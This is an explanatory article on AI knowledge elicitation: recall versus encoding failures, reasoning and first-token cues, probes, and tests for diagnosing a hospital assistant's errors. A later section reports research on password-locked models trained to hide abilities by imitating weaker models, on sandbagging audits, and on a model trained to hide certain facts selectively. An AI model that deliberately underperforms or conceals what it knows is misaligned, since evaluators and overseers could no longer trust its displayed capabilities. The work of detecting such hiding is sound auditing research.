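The Gemini 3 models and GPT-5 encoded between 95% and 98% of the facts. Without reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro encoded but did not recall 26% of all the facts, and GPT-5 34%. With reasoning, these figures fell to 11% and 12%. GPT-5.2 is newer than GPT-5 but encoded fewer of the facts and recalled fewer of those it had encoded. Even so, it had encoded 72% of the facts it failed to produce.

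These percentages depend on a strict definition, which counts a fact as unknown if the model fails any one of four questions. Someone who asks a single question will see fewer failures. GPT-5 passed both questions in the original direction for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded, so it failed about 17% by that standard, compared with about 35% when the reversed questions also count.

From the smallest to the largest of Google's Gemma models, encoding failures fall from 85% to 23% of facts, while recall failures rise from 13% to 32%. Calderon and colleagues conclude that a larger model stores more but does not necessarily recall better. However, a model that has encoded more facts also has more facts it can fail to recall. As a share of the facts each model had encoded, direct recall improves with size, from 6% at 1B to 24%, 37% and then 47% at 27B.

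The KPPO experiment used Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 2.5-7B as task models. Both are between the 4B and 12B versions of Gemma in size. The 4B version had not encoded 57% of the facts, and the 12B version had not encoded 35%. Size is only a rough guide across model families, but KPPO's task models quite likely had real gaps in their knowledge for the optimiser to fill. The same may not be true of a frontier model.

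### Rare facts and reversed questions

Recall failures are more common for rare facts than for popular ones. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most-visited fifth of Wikipedia pages with facts from the least-visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones. Among encoded facts, it directly recalled 84.6% of the popular ones but only 63.3% of the rare ones. Earlier researchers usually attributed errors on rare facts to models lacking the capacity to store them. For the strongest models, that now explains only a small part of the problem, at least for facts found in Wikipedia.

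Recall also depends on the direction of the question. A model that has learned "A is B" often fails when asked what B is, which researchers call the reversal curse. For example, an assistant that has learned from a leaflet that idarucizumab reverses the blood thinner dabigatran might correctly tell a nurse what idarucizumab reverses, but fail when she asks the more urgent question of what reverses dabigatran. GPT-5's recall of encoded facts was 82.9% in the original direction and 74% in reverse.

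In multiple-choice form, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones, and for nine of the 13 models they were easier. The models could evidently link the two names in either direction when the right answer was among the options. A prompt can often list the possible answers even when its writer can't specify which one is right. If the hospital's prompt named all the antidotes in its pharmacy, the assistant would only have to recognise idarucizumab, using what it already knew about each drug. This is an inference from the multiple-choice results, because WikiProfile's questions offer four options each and a pharmacy's list would be longer.

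### Rewording the question and reasoning before the answer

A prompt optimiser may not be able to fix recall failures by rewording the question, even though the fact is already in the weights. Calderon and colleagues found no sign that wording made a difference overall when they compared success rates for the Wikipedia-like and everyday versions of the same questions. They ran 104 tests, covering 13 models, two reasoning settings and four pairs of questions, and none was significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

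This does not rule out an effect of wording. The correction is strict, and if the tests treated the two sets of answers as independent samples, they could have missed a difference of about five points in a single comparison. They also compared only two phrasings, both clear. Recoveries and regressions may also have cancelled out, as they nearly did in several of Mitra and Mahmud's prompt revisions. But an optimiser normally writes a single prompt for all questions, so it gains only if that prompt raises the overall rate, and there was no sign of such a gain between the two phrasings.

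The result contrasts with the gains Jiang and colleagues got from better wordings for BERT. BERT only filled in blanks, so an awkward sentence could easily cause a wrong answer. Current models have been trained extensively to answer questions, which probably makes them less sensitive to the wording of a simple question.

Reasoning had a much larger effect. In models that developers had trained to reason, it recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that the model had encoded but did not know directly. It recovered less than 20% of the facts that the model had not encoded. If reasoning had worked mainly by deriving answers from other facts, it should have helped more with facts the model had never stored. The pattern therefore suggests that reasoning mostly helps a model to find what is already there. (It is not conclusive, because a model that lacks a fact may also lack the related facts from which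 to derive it.)

Reasoning helped most where recall without it was weakest. For Gemini 3 Pro, it raised recall of encoded facts by 20.1 points for rare facts and 11.3 for popular ones. For GPT-5, it raised recall by 19 points on reversed questions and 12 on direct ones, which left a gap of only two points between them.

Prompting a model to think step by step may not have the same effect as training it to reason. Calderon and colleagues tried such a prompt on GPT-4.1 and the Gemma models, which had no special training in reasoning. By the figures in the table, it recovered about a third of GPT-4.1's unrecalled facts and a fifth of those of the largest Gemma model. For the three larger Gemma models, it increased the number of questions answered correctly at least once in eight attempts, but reduced the number answered correctly nearly every time. The prompt seems mainly to have made the answers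 more varied. The models with and without reasoning training also differ in size and training data, so the experiment cannot show how much that training matters.

Even models with that training may not reason in the best way for recall. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) tested four reasoning models on two sets of general-knowledge questions. They found that the models reasoned better for recall when explicitly told to think step by step, an instruction that is unnecessary for mathematics or coding. An optimiser may therefore gain more by changing what the model writes before it answers than by rewording the request. Developers can go further by retraining the model, which changes its weights. According to *Beyond Reasoning* (2026), reinforcement learning can make a model reliably recall facts that it previously produced only on rare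 attempts.

### Why reasoning helps with single-step facts

Recalling a bassist's name has no steps to write out, so it is less obvious why reasoning would help with it than with a long calculation. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) looked for an explanation in three models whose reasoning they could switch on and off without changing the weights. They used 1,000 questions from each of two sets, SimpleQA-Verified and EntityQuestions, and sampled up to 100 answers per question.

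Reasoning made the models more likely to give at least one correct answer, however many answers the researchers sampled. For Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified, the share of questions with at least one correct answer nearly doubled at large sample sizes. So reasoning also drew out correct answers that the model did not give without it, even over many samples. About 90% of these questions need only one step, and the complex ones did not benefit more than the simple ones.

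Part of the effect does not depend on the content of the reasoning. Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the phrase "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Its accuracy still rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. Writing the phrase only once helped less. A transformer performs a limited amount of computation for each token, so extra tokens before the answer give it more computation to retrieve the fact. However, more than about 2,000 tokens of filler made the results on SimpleQA-Verified worse.

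An optimiser can accidentally remove this benefit. If the grader gives bare answers higher scores, the search may settle on an instruction to reply with only a name. That does no harm if the model can reason first, but it could lower recall in a model that has to answer immediately.

The content of the reasoning matters too. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a wrong name without reasoning. With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and reached Birendra. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts from the reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and put the rest into the prompt with reasoning switched off. The model again named Birendra, but when given meaningless text of about the same length instead, it named the seventh king. Across both sets of questions, a short list of related facts recovered most of the improvement from reasoning in the chance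 of at least one right answer. The researchers call this effect factual priming.

Factual priming makes it harder to separate eliciting knowledge from supplying it. The list of kings added information to the prompt, but all of it came from the model's own weights, and it helped the model recall one more fact that was also stored there. If KPPO's added facts worked this way, they could have raised scores by helping the task model recall things it had already learned. An optimiser would struggle to include such facts for every question, though, because the useful ones differ from one question to the next. It could instead tell the assistant to write down the facts it can recall about each drug before answering.

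An assistant following that instruction may write down something false. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of answers were correct when every fact in the reasoning was true, and 26.4% when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Hard questions produce more errors in both the reasoning and the answers, which explains part of the difference. When Gekhman and colleagues compared answers to the same question, they found a smaller but consistent gap.

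### Supplying one token of the answer

If a model fails to recall a fact it has stored, a small hint might be enough, just as the first sound of a name can help a person who has it on the tip of their tongue. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Tip of the Tongue* on 16 open models with 270 million to 72 billion parameters. Their method, First-Token Cueing, starts the model's reply with the first token of the correct answer and lets the model continue. If the answer is Leonardo da Vinci, the cue might be "Leon". They excluded questions with one-token answers, where the cue would be the whole answer, and kept about 12,000 questions in English.

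The cue corrected between 22% and 49% of each model's errors, and at least 40% in all but the three weakest models. It also made some correct answers wrong. For Llama 3.1 8B, it corrected about 2,140 errors and introduced about 420. Opening with a random token instead lowered the accuracy of every model. In further tests on Llama 3.1, a plausible but wrong first token lowered accuracy by 7 to 15 points, and a neutral phrase such as "Given the question, my answer is" made almost no difference.

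However, the cue also reveals part of the answer. A model that has not stored which city hosted the 1900 Olympics can guess Paris once it is given a "P". A token to which the model had given a probability of 1% supplies log₂ 100, or about 6.6, bits of information, which is enough to pick one answer out of 100 equally likely ones. A corrected error therefore does not by itself show that the model had stored the fact.

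The cue leaks the start of the answer, but this matters less for some errors. In 43% of Llama 3.1 8B's errors, the right start was already among the model's likely first tokens, and the cue only had to select it. In the other 57%, the cue supplied a start outside that group. It still corrected 40% of these errors, but the concern that the model guessed the rest of the answer is greatest here.

Sok and colleagues designed a crossed-cue control for these cases. They paired questions with the same type of answer, such as one whose answer is Paris and another whose answer is London. The model answered each question twice, once starting with "P" and once with "L". They chose pairs in which the model had given the two starts about equal probability. Each cue was right for one question and wrong for the other, so a token that is easy to continue could not favour the right answers. If the model were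 only guessing from the cue, it should continue both starts with about equal confidence.

Four models continued the correct start more confidently than the incorrect one on 60% to 67% of questions, where chance would give 50%. If a model always favours the correct start when it has some memory of the answer and otherwise picks at random, 60% would mean it has some memory of the answer for 20% of the questions, and 67% would mean about a third. This is clear evidence of hidden knowledge in some cases, but much of the rest could be guessing.

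Sok and colleagues also found that reasoning was more likely to correct the errors that a cue had corrected than other errors. They had two Llama models reason through each question 16 times without a cue. The 8B model answered correctly at least once for 77% of the errors that the cue had corrected, compared with 59% of all its errors. For the 70B model, the figures were 62% and 47%. One success in 16 attempts is a much weaker standard than Calderon and colleagues used, and some of those successes will have been luck.

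A prompt optimiser cannot use this kind of cue directly, because every question needs a different token and choosing the right one requires knowing the answer. Searching for the token does not work well either. When the researchers had Llama 3.1 8B try 36 possible first characters for each question, at least one attempt was correct for two-thirds of the questions. But the model was usually more confident in its own wrong start, so choosing by confidence gained little. The researchers suggest getting the start of the answer from an outside source, such as a document search, but the prompt would then be supplying part of the answer rather than drawing it all from the model.

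### Facts outside Wikipedia

Models are more likely to encode facts from Wikipedia than from almost any other source, because developers favour it as training text and may train a model on the same page many times. Calderon and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other sources. Their results for rare facts also come from pages that few people visit, and these are not necessarily facts that few documents mention.

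The passages in WikiProfile may also let a model infer a fact it never stored. One question is which museum received a fossil called Apex on loan in December 2024. A model that had never read about the loan might still guess the American Museum of Natural History from a few sentences about an American dinosaur skeleton. The researchers tried to exclude guessable answers, but they relied on a language model to identify them.

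If GPT-5 had inferred, rather than stored, a tenth of the facts that counted as encoded, and had recalled none of them in the ordinary questions, the share of facts that it had truly encoded but did not recall without reasoning would fall from 34% to 24%, which is still large. The share that it failed to recall even with reasoning could fall from 12% to below 3%. The evidence that models have a large recall problem when they answer immediately is therefore quite robust, but the evidence that much of it remains after reasoning is weaker.

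Other tests suggest that missing knowledge explains more of the failures. *Weakness Localization Is Not Enough* (2026) compared recall with recognition, where the model only has to identify the right answer. When models failed to recall an answer, they recognised it in 37.8% of cases and failed to recognise it in 62.2%. Some of the correct identifications may have been lucky guesses. Failing to recognise an answer does not prove that the model lacks the fact, but a new prompt is less likely to help in those cases.

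Recall also varies widely by subject. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested little-known facts on which sources disagree, and counted recall as complete only if a model gave both reported answers. Averaged over models, recall was complete for 38.7% of questions about people, organisations and events, 12.0% about government and civic affairs, and 6.2% about consumer products. The study suggests that these differences may partly reflect how often Wikipedia appears in training data, since prices and vote counts probably get less exposure there than prominent people do. It did not measure whether the models had encoded the facts, so some of the missing answers could be recall failures.

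Medical advice also changes over time. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) took multiple-choice questions based on current clinical guidelines and changed the year, so that the right answer came from an older version. Accuracy fell to between 25% and 54% of its level on the current guidelines. The models may have lost the older advice, or they may have stored it without reliably linking it to its date. In either case, a hospital that still follows an earlier guideline would do well to include the text in the prompt.

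Adapting a model to a specialist field can cause recall failures. In *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026), fine-tuning on questions from one domain improved answers in that domain but cut accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, from 65.0% to 44.0%. Scores on two multiple-choice tests, one of them medical, stayed about the same or rose slightly. The model could apparently still recognise much of what it no longer produced unaided. A hospital that has fine-tuned its assistant may therefore gain more from elicitation than the original model's results suggest.

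Newer models still have this difficulty, at least on demanding questions. *ListQA* (2026) tested models available in April 2026 on questions that ask for complete lists of facts. When each item also needed further details, only Gemini 3.1 Pro scored above 50%, and only just. Most models scored below 30% on these lists even with reasoning, which raised scores more on simple lists than on complex ones. These scores do not distinguish facts a model lacks from facts it failed to recall either, but they show that reasoning is far from a complete remedy.

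The method behind WikiProfile could also sort a hospital's own facts, because Calderon and colleagues designed it for use with other collections of text. Drug leaflets would be a natural place to start, since many are public and models were probably trained on them. The hospital's private billing codes would mostly be classed as encoding failures, because a model given the code table up to the entry for a telephone assessment could not complete that entry from memory. If it nevertheless completed many such entries correctly, either the codes follow a pattern or the table was in its training data.

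## How to tell an elicitation failure from a knowledge deficit

Suppose the hospital's assistant has failed 60 questions about drug interactions, and a pharmacist wants to know why. Eight tests can help. The easiest is to ask the same question again, and the hardest is to train a copy of the model. The pharmacist can run most of them just by sending the model questions, but needs access to the weights to test its internal states.

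The pharmacist should first check that the reference answers are right and that the prompt states everything the grader wants. Rerunning the original prompt also gives a useful baseline. If the assistant answers some questions correctly only half the time, it will have failed some of the 60 by bad luck, and a second attempt with the same prompt will fix about half of those.

### Asking the same question again

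In repeated sampling, the tester asks the model the same question several times, with random variation switched on, and counts the right answers. If most are right, the model has the fact and the first error was due to chance. If only a few are right, the model may have the fact but recall it unreliably, or it may be guessing.

Guessing is a serious problem on multiple-choice questions. With four options, a blind guess is wrong with probability 3/4, so the chance of at least one right answer in eight tries is

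1 − (3/4)⁸ ≈ 0.90.

By that standard, a model with no knowledge would appear to know 90% of the material. Requiring at least five right answers out of eight cuts the figure to about 3%, but only if each guess is independent. A model with a groundless preference for one answer may choose it all eight times and be right on a quarter of the questions. Shuffling the options corrects for a preference for the letter B, but not for a preference for a familiar drug name.

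Repeated sampling therefore needs open-ended questions. Eight blind guesses at a five-digit billing code have a 0.008% chance of including the right one. The answers to some open-ended questions are still easy to guess because there are few possibilities. For *Inside-Out*, a study of facts that models hold but do not express, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked about spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers, but left out capital cities, partly because there are only about 200.

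If the questions exist only in four-option form, the tester can correct the score. Suppose the model knows a share k of the answers and guesses evenly on the rest. Its accuracy is then k + (1 − k)/4, which gives

k = (accuracy − 1/4) / (3/4).

Llama 3.1-8B scored 28.3% on medical codes in the experiments by Xu and colleagues. Correcting for guessing gives (0.283 − 0.25)/0.75, an estimate that the model knew about 4% of the answers. With KPPO's prompt it scored 51.7%, which the same correction lowers to 36%. The first estimate is rough because the test had only about 60 questions, and the true share could be between zero and about a fifth.

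The formula also assumes that the model either knows an answer or guesses at random from all the options. A model that always rules out two wrong options of the four and guesses between the others will score 50%, which the formula converts to knowing a third of the answers, though the model is certain of none. This partial knowledge matters for diagnosis because a better prompt might build on it.

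A short run of wrong answers is weak evidence that a model lacks the knowledge. After eight failures in a row, the chance of a right answer on each attempt could still be as high as 31%, at 95% confidence. It takes about 100 consecutive failures to lower that limit to 3%.

### Rewording the question and allowing reasoning

For the paraphrase test, the pharmacist asks the question in several ways and removes anything irrelevant, such as the four pages of notes accompanying the nurse's question about ibuprofen. *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* lists irrelevant context among the reasons models get known facts wrong, and reports that it does more harm when it is related to the question. Details about the user can affect the answer too. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research in which some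 models gave worse answers to people who said they were uneducated.

If one wording reliably produces the right answer without giving it away, the fact was in the weights. Greenblatt and colleagues count a prompt as reasonable if it does not effectively provide the ability under test. In a test of translating French words, for example, a reasonable prompt could tell the model to imitate a professional translator but could not include a French–English dictionary. Prompts from an optimiser need careful reading because they may contain facts copied from the training examples.

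Trying many wordings also gives the model more chances to guess correctly. The best of ten paraphrases will therefore owe some of its success to luck, and the tester should confirm it with new attempts. Failure on every paraphrase is only weak evidence of a knowledge deficit, because Calderon and colleagues found that even the strongest models, when they answer without reasoning, fail to recall many facts they have encoded.

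Letting the model reason before it answers is a stronger test, because reasoning recovers many of those facts. The prompt should explicitly ask for step-by-step thinking. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* found that this helps recall even in models trained to reason. The token limit should also be generous.

When a model reasons before giving a right answer, it may have recalled the answer or inferred it. The assistant might recall the warning about warfarin and ibuprofen, or it might work out the danger from what each drug does to the blood and the stomach. Both count as elicitation because everything came from the weights, but an inference can go wrong at any step. The written reasoning often shows which facts the answer relied on, so the pharmacist can check them. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman and colleagues improved accuracy by prioritising answers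 whose reasoning contained no false facts.

### Offering options and restoring the source

A model that cannot produce an answer may still recognise it. To test this, the pharmacist lists the right answer with several plausible wrong ones, shuffles them between attempts and corrects the score for guessing. If the assistant still does better than chance, it holds at least some information about the fact. The wrong options must be of the same kind as the right one, because an assistant given one antidote and three vitamins can pick the antidote without knowing which drug it reverses.

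A model can fail at recognition because of a bias in how it answers. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, 1,200 logical conclusions to check, half of them valid. It answered "yes" every time and so scored 50%. Yet when a randomly chosen valid conclusion was compared with a randomly chosen invalid one, the model's preference for "yes" over "no", measured from the probabilities it gave the two words, was stronger for the valid one 88.7% of the time.

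The model distinguished good conclusions from bad ones fairly well, but its bias toward "yes" was so strong that this ability never affected the answer. Villuri and colleagues raised its accuracy to 81.0% by changing one number, the cut-off between the two answers. Putting four worked examples in the prompt raised accuracy to 81.9%, mostly through the same shift. A prompt can therefore produce a very large gain without adding knowledge. This was a test of logic, but the same check works for facts if the provider reveals the model's output probabilities.

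If recognition fails too, the tester can restore the original context and have the model continue the source text, as Calderon and colleagues did to test for encoding. A correct continuation shows that the fact is in the weights, unless the passage makes it easy to guess. To check, the tester could give the same passage to a model whose training ended before the fact existed. If the older model also continues it correctly, the result is not evidence of memory.

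A model that continues one text incorrectly may still have learned the fact from another, so several sources are worth trying. A private fact, such as a billing code, may have no public source to try.

### Supplying the fact

In the next test, the pharmacist puts the exact fact in the prompt and asks the question again. A right answer shows that the assistant can use the fact when given it, but the fact may already have been in the weights, since a reminder also helps with a recall failure. If the answer is still wrong, the problem is something else, such as a missing skill, an unclear instruction or a long prompt in which the assistant overlooked the fact.

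Adding related material to a prompt is a different test from supplying the right facts. In the experiments by Xu and colleagues, web search results raised Llama's score on medical codes by about 18 points but left its score on licensing-exam cases unchanged at 69.0%. Adding similar solved questions reduced the exam score to 57.0% and cut accuracy on legal holdings from 49.0% to 32.0%. These results do not show that Llama could not use the right facts, because the searches may have missed them and the solved questions may have been a distraction.

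Two variations make the test more informative. One adds a true but irrelevant fact of the same length, to check whether any extra text changes the answer. The other supplies an invented fact, such as a false billing code in a test copy of the assistant. If the assistant gives the invented code, it is using the prompt and not its memory.

The third variation supplies the fact and the steps for using it. If the assistant gets a code's check digit wrong when the prompt contains only the formula, but right when it also contains a worked calculation, it needed the procedure spelled out. If it still makes arithmetic mistakes, the hospital should give it a calculator or use a stronger model.

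### Probing the model's internal states

With access to the weights, a researcher can look for knowledge that never appears in the model's answers. The usual tool is a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations to predict something, such as whether an answer is correct.

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues define knowledge as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. They take every possible pair of one right and one plausible wrong answer to a question, and a scoring method gives each answer a number. The model's knowledge of the fact, according to that method, is

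K = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all pairs).

One question asks which company makes the Volvo B58, which is a bus, though BMW also has an engine called B58. The candidates included two right answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Ranking the answers by Gemma 2 9B's probability of writing them put the right answer higher in three of the eight pairs, so K was 0.375. Ranking them by Gemma's probability of agreeing, when asked, that each was correct did so in five pairs. The probe ranked all eight pairs correctly.

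By this definition, a model has hidden knowledge if a method that uses its internal states gives a clearly higher average K than every method that uses only its output probabilities. Gekhman and colleagues tested this on about 1,700 questions with Gemma, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question, had another model grade them, and added the correct answer if it had not come up. The probe gave a higher K than the best output-based score for all three models and all four types of fact. The relative increase averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

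For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. But for 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it. If the probe was measuring the model's knowledge, even 1,000 wrong answers do not prove that the model lacks a fact.

The main objection is that the probe may have learned the answers from its own training data, much as a tuned soft prompt memorised arbitrary word labels. To guard against this, Gekhman and colleagues removed test questions from the training data, along with reversed versions of them, since learning whom Anna married would reveal whom her husband married. They also trained the probe mostly on questions the model could already answer, pairing its right answer with a wrong one it sometimes gave. The probe therefore had to learn to tell right answers from wrong ones to the same question,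 and could not succeed just by detecting when the model was unsure.

These precautions rule out simple memorisation of the test facts, but not general patterns, such as a few manufacturers being the right answer unusually often. Such patterns are unlikely to explain the whole gap, because it also appeared for spouses, where few answers recur.

Other studies give reasons for caution about probes in general. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. Probes on a different model's activations often did as well as probes on the model's own, probably because models tend to fail on the same questions. On factual questions that only one of the two models answered correctly, probes on the model's own activations did about 5% better, but they had no such advantage in mathematics.

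Villuri and colleagues found that ten surface features of a written answer could match or beat a probe at predicting whether the answer was right. In their logic test, where wording was much less predictive, the probe ranked conclusions better than the output probabilities did (96.4% versus 88.7%). In a model with 8 billion parameters, the difference was less than one percentage point. A tester should therefore check the wording and the output probabilities before concluding that a probe has found hidden knowledge.

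*Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) also found that probes identified the right option more often than the models chose it. But probes can respond to irrelevant changes in the input. *GRADE* (2026) found that adding documents to a prompt changed the activations markedly whether or not the answer was correct. A probe trained on short questions may therefore be unreliable once the hospital adds a code table to the prompt.

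A probe's failure to find a piece of knowledge is weak evidence that the model lacks it, because the probe reads only the activations that a particular prompt produces, and the weights may hold more. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give the example of models that have undergone "unlearning", training meant to erase knowledge. Probes on some of these models did badly, yet people could still recover the knowledge with the right prompts.

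### Training a model with a known hidden skill

The last test is to train the model briefly and see whether its answers improve. If a few examples produce a large gain, they probably brought out something the model already had, since they contain too little information to teach it from scratch. To find out how well this test works, researchers need models with known abilities.

Greenblatt and colleagues built such models by training them to answer well when a password appeared in the prompt and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. One strong coding model, for example, learned to write poor programs like those of a model about a seventh of its size unless the password was in the prompt. They then tried to restore the ability without the password.

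On tasks with long answers, such as programming, training on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice exam questions needed a few hundred examples, perhaps because a single letter carries much less information than a program. Training on examples that were often wrong gave worse results, however many there were.

*The Elicitation Game* later used models of this kind to compare ways of bringing out hidden abilities. Fine-tuning worked best, and prompting succeeded on some tasks but not on programming. Adding a fixed vector to the activations failed. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) revisited that last result in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*. They found the direction in which activations with the password differ from those without it. They then set the component along that direction to the value it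 has when the password is present, at a few selected layers.

On multiple-choice questions, this recovered between 94% and 101% of the lost accuracy in eleven models, without changing their weights. In a model that the researchers examined closely, accuracy did not improve until the component had moved about 60% of the way to its unlocked value, and then it jumped, so a weaker intervention would have shown no sign of the ability. The method also failed on models whose extra training had scrambled their activations, although they still had the ability.

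Le and colleagues' method needs examples of the model in its unlocked state, so it cannot diagnose an assistant that has no password. It is useful here for checking other tests, since it shows that a test can completely miss an ability the model has. Ordinary recall failures may be harder to fix than a password lock, because a lock affects a whole skill, while recall varies from fact to fact.

A gain after training does not prove that a model had a hidden ability. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) found that training on one correct demonstration restored full performance in models that hid their abilities, but sometimes also improved models that hid nothing.

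### Training on some facts and testing on others

Training on the failed questions would teach the model the answers. Deeb and Roger avoided this by training on one set of facts and testing on another that could not be inferred from the first. For instance, learning the year of one historical event seldom reveals the year of another. If accuracy on the second set rises above chance, the knowledge must already have been in the weights.

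They used the design to find out whether unlearning removes facts or only makes them harder to reach. They applied three unlearning methods, mainly to Llama 3 8B, then retrained the model on 628 of the affected facts and tested it on 157 others. They measured success as

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining.

For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method, as long as unlearning left the model's other abilities largely intact. Most of the information was therefore still in the model after unlearning.

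The questions had four options, so guessing inflates the rate somewhat. Suppose the original model scored 80% and the unlearned one recovered to 70.4%, a rate of 88%. Corrected for guessing, the scores are 73% and 61%, and the rate is about 83%, which is still far too high for unlearning to have removed the facts.

As a control, Deeb and Roger used randomly generated names and birth years. A model that had never learned the birth years reached at most 31.2% on the second set after training on the first. This is a little above the 25% expected from guessing, but it was the best of several training runs, and picking the best favours lucky ones. So training on some of these facts taught the model little or nothing about the rest.

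Deeb and Roger then taught a model the birth years and tried to remove them. With two of the three unlearning methods, the recovery rate stayed below 35%. The facts may have been gone, or retraining may have failed to recover them. They point out that a model might hide each fact in a separate place, so that recovering some would not help recover the others. In one stress test, they trained a model to hide certain birth years while still giving others, and made sure that the hidden ones stayed in its weights. Retraining raised accuracy from 35% to 83%, so retraining can work even when a model hides facts selectively.

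The hospital could do the same with drug interactions. It would fine-tune a copy of the assistant on some interactions and test it on others, splitting the facts by drug class so that training on ibuprofen could not help with naproxen. If the copy scored higher than the original on the second set, that would show that the original contained knowledge missing from its answers, perhaps because it was giving the wrong kind of answer. The hospital should also run a control with invented drug names. If the score on those rises just as much, fine-tuning has only made the assistant guess more often or more accurately.

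### When absence becomes probable

A fact may be in the weights even if all eight tests fail to find it, because another prompt, probe or training method might have worked. Failures can still make absence probable. Let p be the probability, before testing, that the fact is in the weights, and d the chance that the tests would detect it if it were. If all the tests fail, and false detections are rare enough to ignore, the probability that the fact is present becomes

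p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p).

Suppose the probability p that the model knows a fact is 50% before testing. If the tests detect 90% of the facts a model knows, failing all of them lowers that probability to 9%. If they detect only 40%, it is still 37.5%. Treating the tests as independent would overstate their combined detection rate, because when one paraphrase fails to elicit a fact the model knows, another is likely to fail too.

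A tester can estimate d by running the same tests on facts that the model is known to hold but does not readily produce. Models with password locks or planted facts provide such cases, though facts hidden this way may be easier to recover than naturally forgotten ones. If the tests rarely find these known facts, then failing to find another fact is only weak evidence that the model lacks it.

The origin of a fact often matters more than any test. If the hospital created a random billing code after the model's training ended and never published it, the probability p that the model knows the code is almost zero before testing. If p is 1%, failing a set of tests that detects 40% of known facts lowers it to about 0.6%. A widely published drug interaction starts with a high p, so a few failed prompts should not persuade the pharmacist that the assistant lacks it.

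Testers can also compare the real facts with invented ones of the same form. If the assistant does no better on the hospital's codes than on codes the tester made up, there is no sign that it has learned anything about the real ones. The model is most likely to lack a fact when this comparison shows no difference, the fact was unlikely to be in the training data, and the tests work well on similar facts that the model does know.

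### Choosing a remedy from the results

A failing task usually contains several kinds of error, so the tester should sort the questions individually and count how many fit each pattern.

| Pattern of results | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Usually right when asked again | Random variation | Take the most common of several answers |
| Right when asked plainly, wrong with the original prompt | The prompt gets in the way | Shorten or reword it, by hand or with an optimiser |
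| Right only after reasoning | Hard to recall directly, or worked out from other facts | Ask for step-by-step reasoning and allow enough tokens |
| Wrong as an open question, right among options | Recall failure or partial knowledge | List the possible answers in the prompt |
| Right only in the original source text | Severe recall failure | Supply the fact, or retrain the model to recall it |
| Wrong in ordinary tests, but better after training on unrelated facts | Knowledge that the prompts failed to bring out | Search for better prompts, or use the retrained model |
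| Wrong in every test until the prompt contains the fact | Probably a knowledge deficit | Supply the fact |
| Wrong with the fact, right with the fact and worked steps | Missing procedure | Put the steps in the prompt |
| Wrong even with the fact and the steps | Missing skill | Use a tool, a stronger model or further training |
| Factually right, but marked wrong | Unstated requirement or faulty grading | State the requirement or correct the grader |

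## Ways of supplying the missing knowledge, and their limits

Once the tests point to a knowledge deficit, there are several ways to supply the missing information. Comparisons of these methods are often hard to interpret, because the model may already have known some of the material. Testing translation to and from Kalamang, a Papuan language that linguists documented only recently, nearly rules this out.

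### A language from one book

In 2023, Tanzer and colleagues introduced Machine Translation from One Book, a benchmark that tests whether a model can translate between English and Kalamang. Models had seen almost no Kalamang in pretraining, so they had to rely on supplied material, chiefly a 500-page grammar with over 1,000 translated example sentences. The usual score, chrF, runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many short strings of characters a translation shares with a reference translation. According to *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (2025), the original system scored 45.8 when translating into Kalamang, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro later reached 59.1 with the whole grammar in its context.

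This looked like evidence that a model could learn a language's rules from a book. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) tested that idea in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* by splitting the book into its translated examples and its explanations. They gave each part to the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash and scored its translations of 100 sentences with a version of chrF that also counts matching words.

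| Text in the prompt | Length in words | Score into Kalamang | Score into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Whole grammar book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Only the book's examples | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Only the book's explanations | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Five example sentences retrieved for each word | 800 | 38.9 | 33.4 |

The examples make up less than a fifth of the book, but by themselves they produced 85% of its benefit for translation into Kalamang and all of its benefit for translation into English. The explanations also helped a little, apparently because they mention Kalamang words. Across all the prompts, the score closely followed the share of the test's vocabulary that appeared in the prompt.

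Vocabulary is a large set of mostly arbitrary facts, like the hospital's billing codes. Although each grammatical rule covers many sentences, the rules did little to improve Gemini's translations. Gemini did get better at telling real Kalamang sentences from scrambled ones when Aycock and colleagues condensed the rules into a list of standard features, such as word order, and added the examples.

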